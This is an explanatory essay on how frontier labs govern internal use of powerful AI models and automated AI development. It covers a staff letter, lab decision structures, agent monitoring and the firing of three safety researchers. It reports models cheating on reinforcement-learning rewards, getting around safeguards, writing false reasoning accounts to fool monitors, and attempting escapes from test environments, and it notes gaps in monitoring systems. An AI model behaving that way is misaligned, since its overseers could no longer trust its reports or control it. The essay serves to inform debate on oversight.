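The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* is the largest public statement by frontier-lab staff. In a single-sentence request, which Lifland and colleagues quote, the signers ask the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They mean the frontier of "automated AI development", the use of AI to build AI.

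The letter's signers ask for the means to carry out a slowdown, such as ways to check how a lab in another country uses its chips, but not for a slowdown itself. Someone who thinks labs should stop tomorrow could sign, and so could someone who expects never to need the tools. The signers also ask nothing of their own employers, so a lab could satisfy the whole letter without changing a training schedule.

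More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by early August. The highest published count, about 1,337, comes from the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who lists senior signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so this was not a staff revolt against management. The letter shows that many people at rival companies, including some who run them, want a government to make slowing down possible, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if no government did.

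### "They will in fact be able to trick us"

By November, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted not just tools but a complete halt to training new models. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely, though some of those employees thought the problem could be fixed.

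The sources gave two main technical reasons. More capable models are better at earning rewards in reinforcement learning by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and sometimes write a false account of it that satisfies the people or programs monitoring them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and many of the methods that have worked so far would then fail.

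The people Mills describes were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, and whether to train them at all. Keeping models internal would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not address the researcher's worry, because a model that can deceive its makers can do so without being released. Some people inside and outside the companies still see internal use as a solution, with the public getting access through products for particular kinds of work.

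In response, OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither spokesperson, as Mills reports their replies, denied that the debates took place. That makes the report more credible on this point, though we can't tell from two dozen sources how common the fears are among thousands of employees. Some of the sources also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This claim is harder to assess, because employees who lose an argument with a manager often think the manager hasn't understood it.

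In an earlier set of interviews, from 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to 25 AI researchers from frontier labs and universities. Twenty ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. The blog post *AI Isn’t Just Improving* uses this finding to argue that the public will see less and less of the race. The sample is small, but the interviewers asked everyone about the same subjects, so their results depend less than Mills's on who chose to talk. The seventeen made their prediction before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

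### Who can say no?

Only a few people can formally stop a lab from using its own model, and the labs' published safety policies name some of them. A worried employee without that power can still object, resign or call a reporter. The table follows the 2025 versions of the policies, but Anthropic rewrote much of its policy in February 2026.

| Lab | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule them |
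|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal safety and testing teams | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or someone he designates | The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind | Safety researchers and testing teams | Councils of senior staff at DeepMind or Google | Google's senior management |

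Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for ensuring that the company follows its own policy. Kaplan, the chief scientist, took the post in 2024. Under the 2025 policy, the decision therefore lay with two co-founders, one of whom also helped lead the research that a refusal would interrupt. The November delay suggests that they might still refuse, but they didn't need agreement from anyone independent of the company to approve.

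Anthropic set up an unusual check on its board, a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of the directors. The trust could in time replace a board that ignored safety, but that process is far too slow for a decision like February's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive, who decides. The board can reverse his decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee gained a firmer role in October 2025, when OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware as part of its corporate restructuring. The committee can now halt a model's release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. This veto is held by people who don't run the company day to day, but it applies most clearly to release. A decision to use a model to help develop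 its successor comes earlier and produces nothing the public can see.

Google DeepMind spreads the decision more widely. Its February 2025 framework names three councils that might approve a response to a dangerous capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It doesn't specify which makes the final decision. According to FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of the lab's thresholds for AI research as not reached, so the model would not have needed a safety case before large-scale internal use.

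Formal authority also matters less if the people below it have strong reasons to keep going. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that Lilian Weng had left the start-up Thinking Machines Lab to lead RSI at OpenAI. A person whose job is to make self-improvement work will see its benefits every day, so someone else needs the same access to the facts and enough standing to refuse to continue.

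### Stopping an agent is easier than stopping a project

Labs have put more effort into stopping individual agents. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI introduced tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the teams can't resolve an alert in that time, the tools pause the activity. Fortune reports that Anthropic built a system that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

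An automatic pause has a great advantage over a committee because nobody has to win an argument first, but it works only on activity that the monitors can detect. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI used in July to watch its internal agents. OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

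Internal models have often had less protection than public ones. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A lab may have a good reason to switch off a filter, such as letting security staff study attacks. But an approval for internal use means little if the people giving it wrongly assume that the model has the public version's safeguards.

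When one agent is paused, the engineers who receive the alert can restart the task after fixing the fault, and they usually should. Whether the project should continue is a separate question, and decisions to stop giving agents that kind of work return to the executives.

### No outside veto on internal use

In a June report, OpenAI wrote that "democratic governments", and not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic wrote the next day that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, and promised to study how to make that possible. OpenAI's view about who should ultimately decide is reasonable, but it leaves the decisions with OpenAI for now.

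The 30-day government preview in President Trump's June executive order also doesn't require a lab's own researchers to stop using a model during the preview. It is voluntary and covers only models above a threshold that agencies set through a classified process (Internet Governance Project, 2026).

*The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy, compares a lab to a pilot waiting to take off in a plane with an unexplained fault while a rival departs. If nobody outside can stop the flight or punish the pilot afterwards, safety is "just a belief held inside the cockpit". The comparison is a little too harsh, since California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a large penalty would give every lab a reason to be careful. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and as of early December 2026, labs did not need approval from any American regulator to use a new model in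 their research.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

With no outside veto, much depends on whether employees can raise concerns without losing their jobs. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

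The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed, and each side could be partly right. A frontier lab has good reasons to control sensitive information, because a description of a weakness in its monitoring would help an attacker or a model evade the monitoring. But evaluators need such descriptions. If the rules for sharing them are unclear, the employees who help evaluators most will run the greatest risk of breaking the rules.

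There could be a chilling effect even if OpenAI didn't intend one. A researcher who notices that a banned model helped design an experiment may be afraid to tell an evaluator if three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute like this. A lab could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves an evaluator.

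It is hard to measure how much the firings silenced people, because those who stay silent leave little evidence. Six weeks later, people familiar with OpenAI's internal debates still described them to Mills, though the researcher she quotes did so anonymously.
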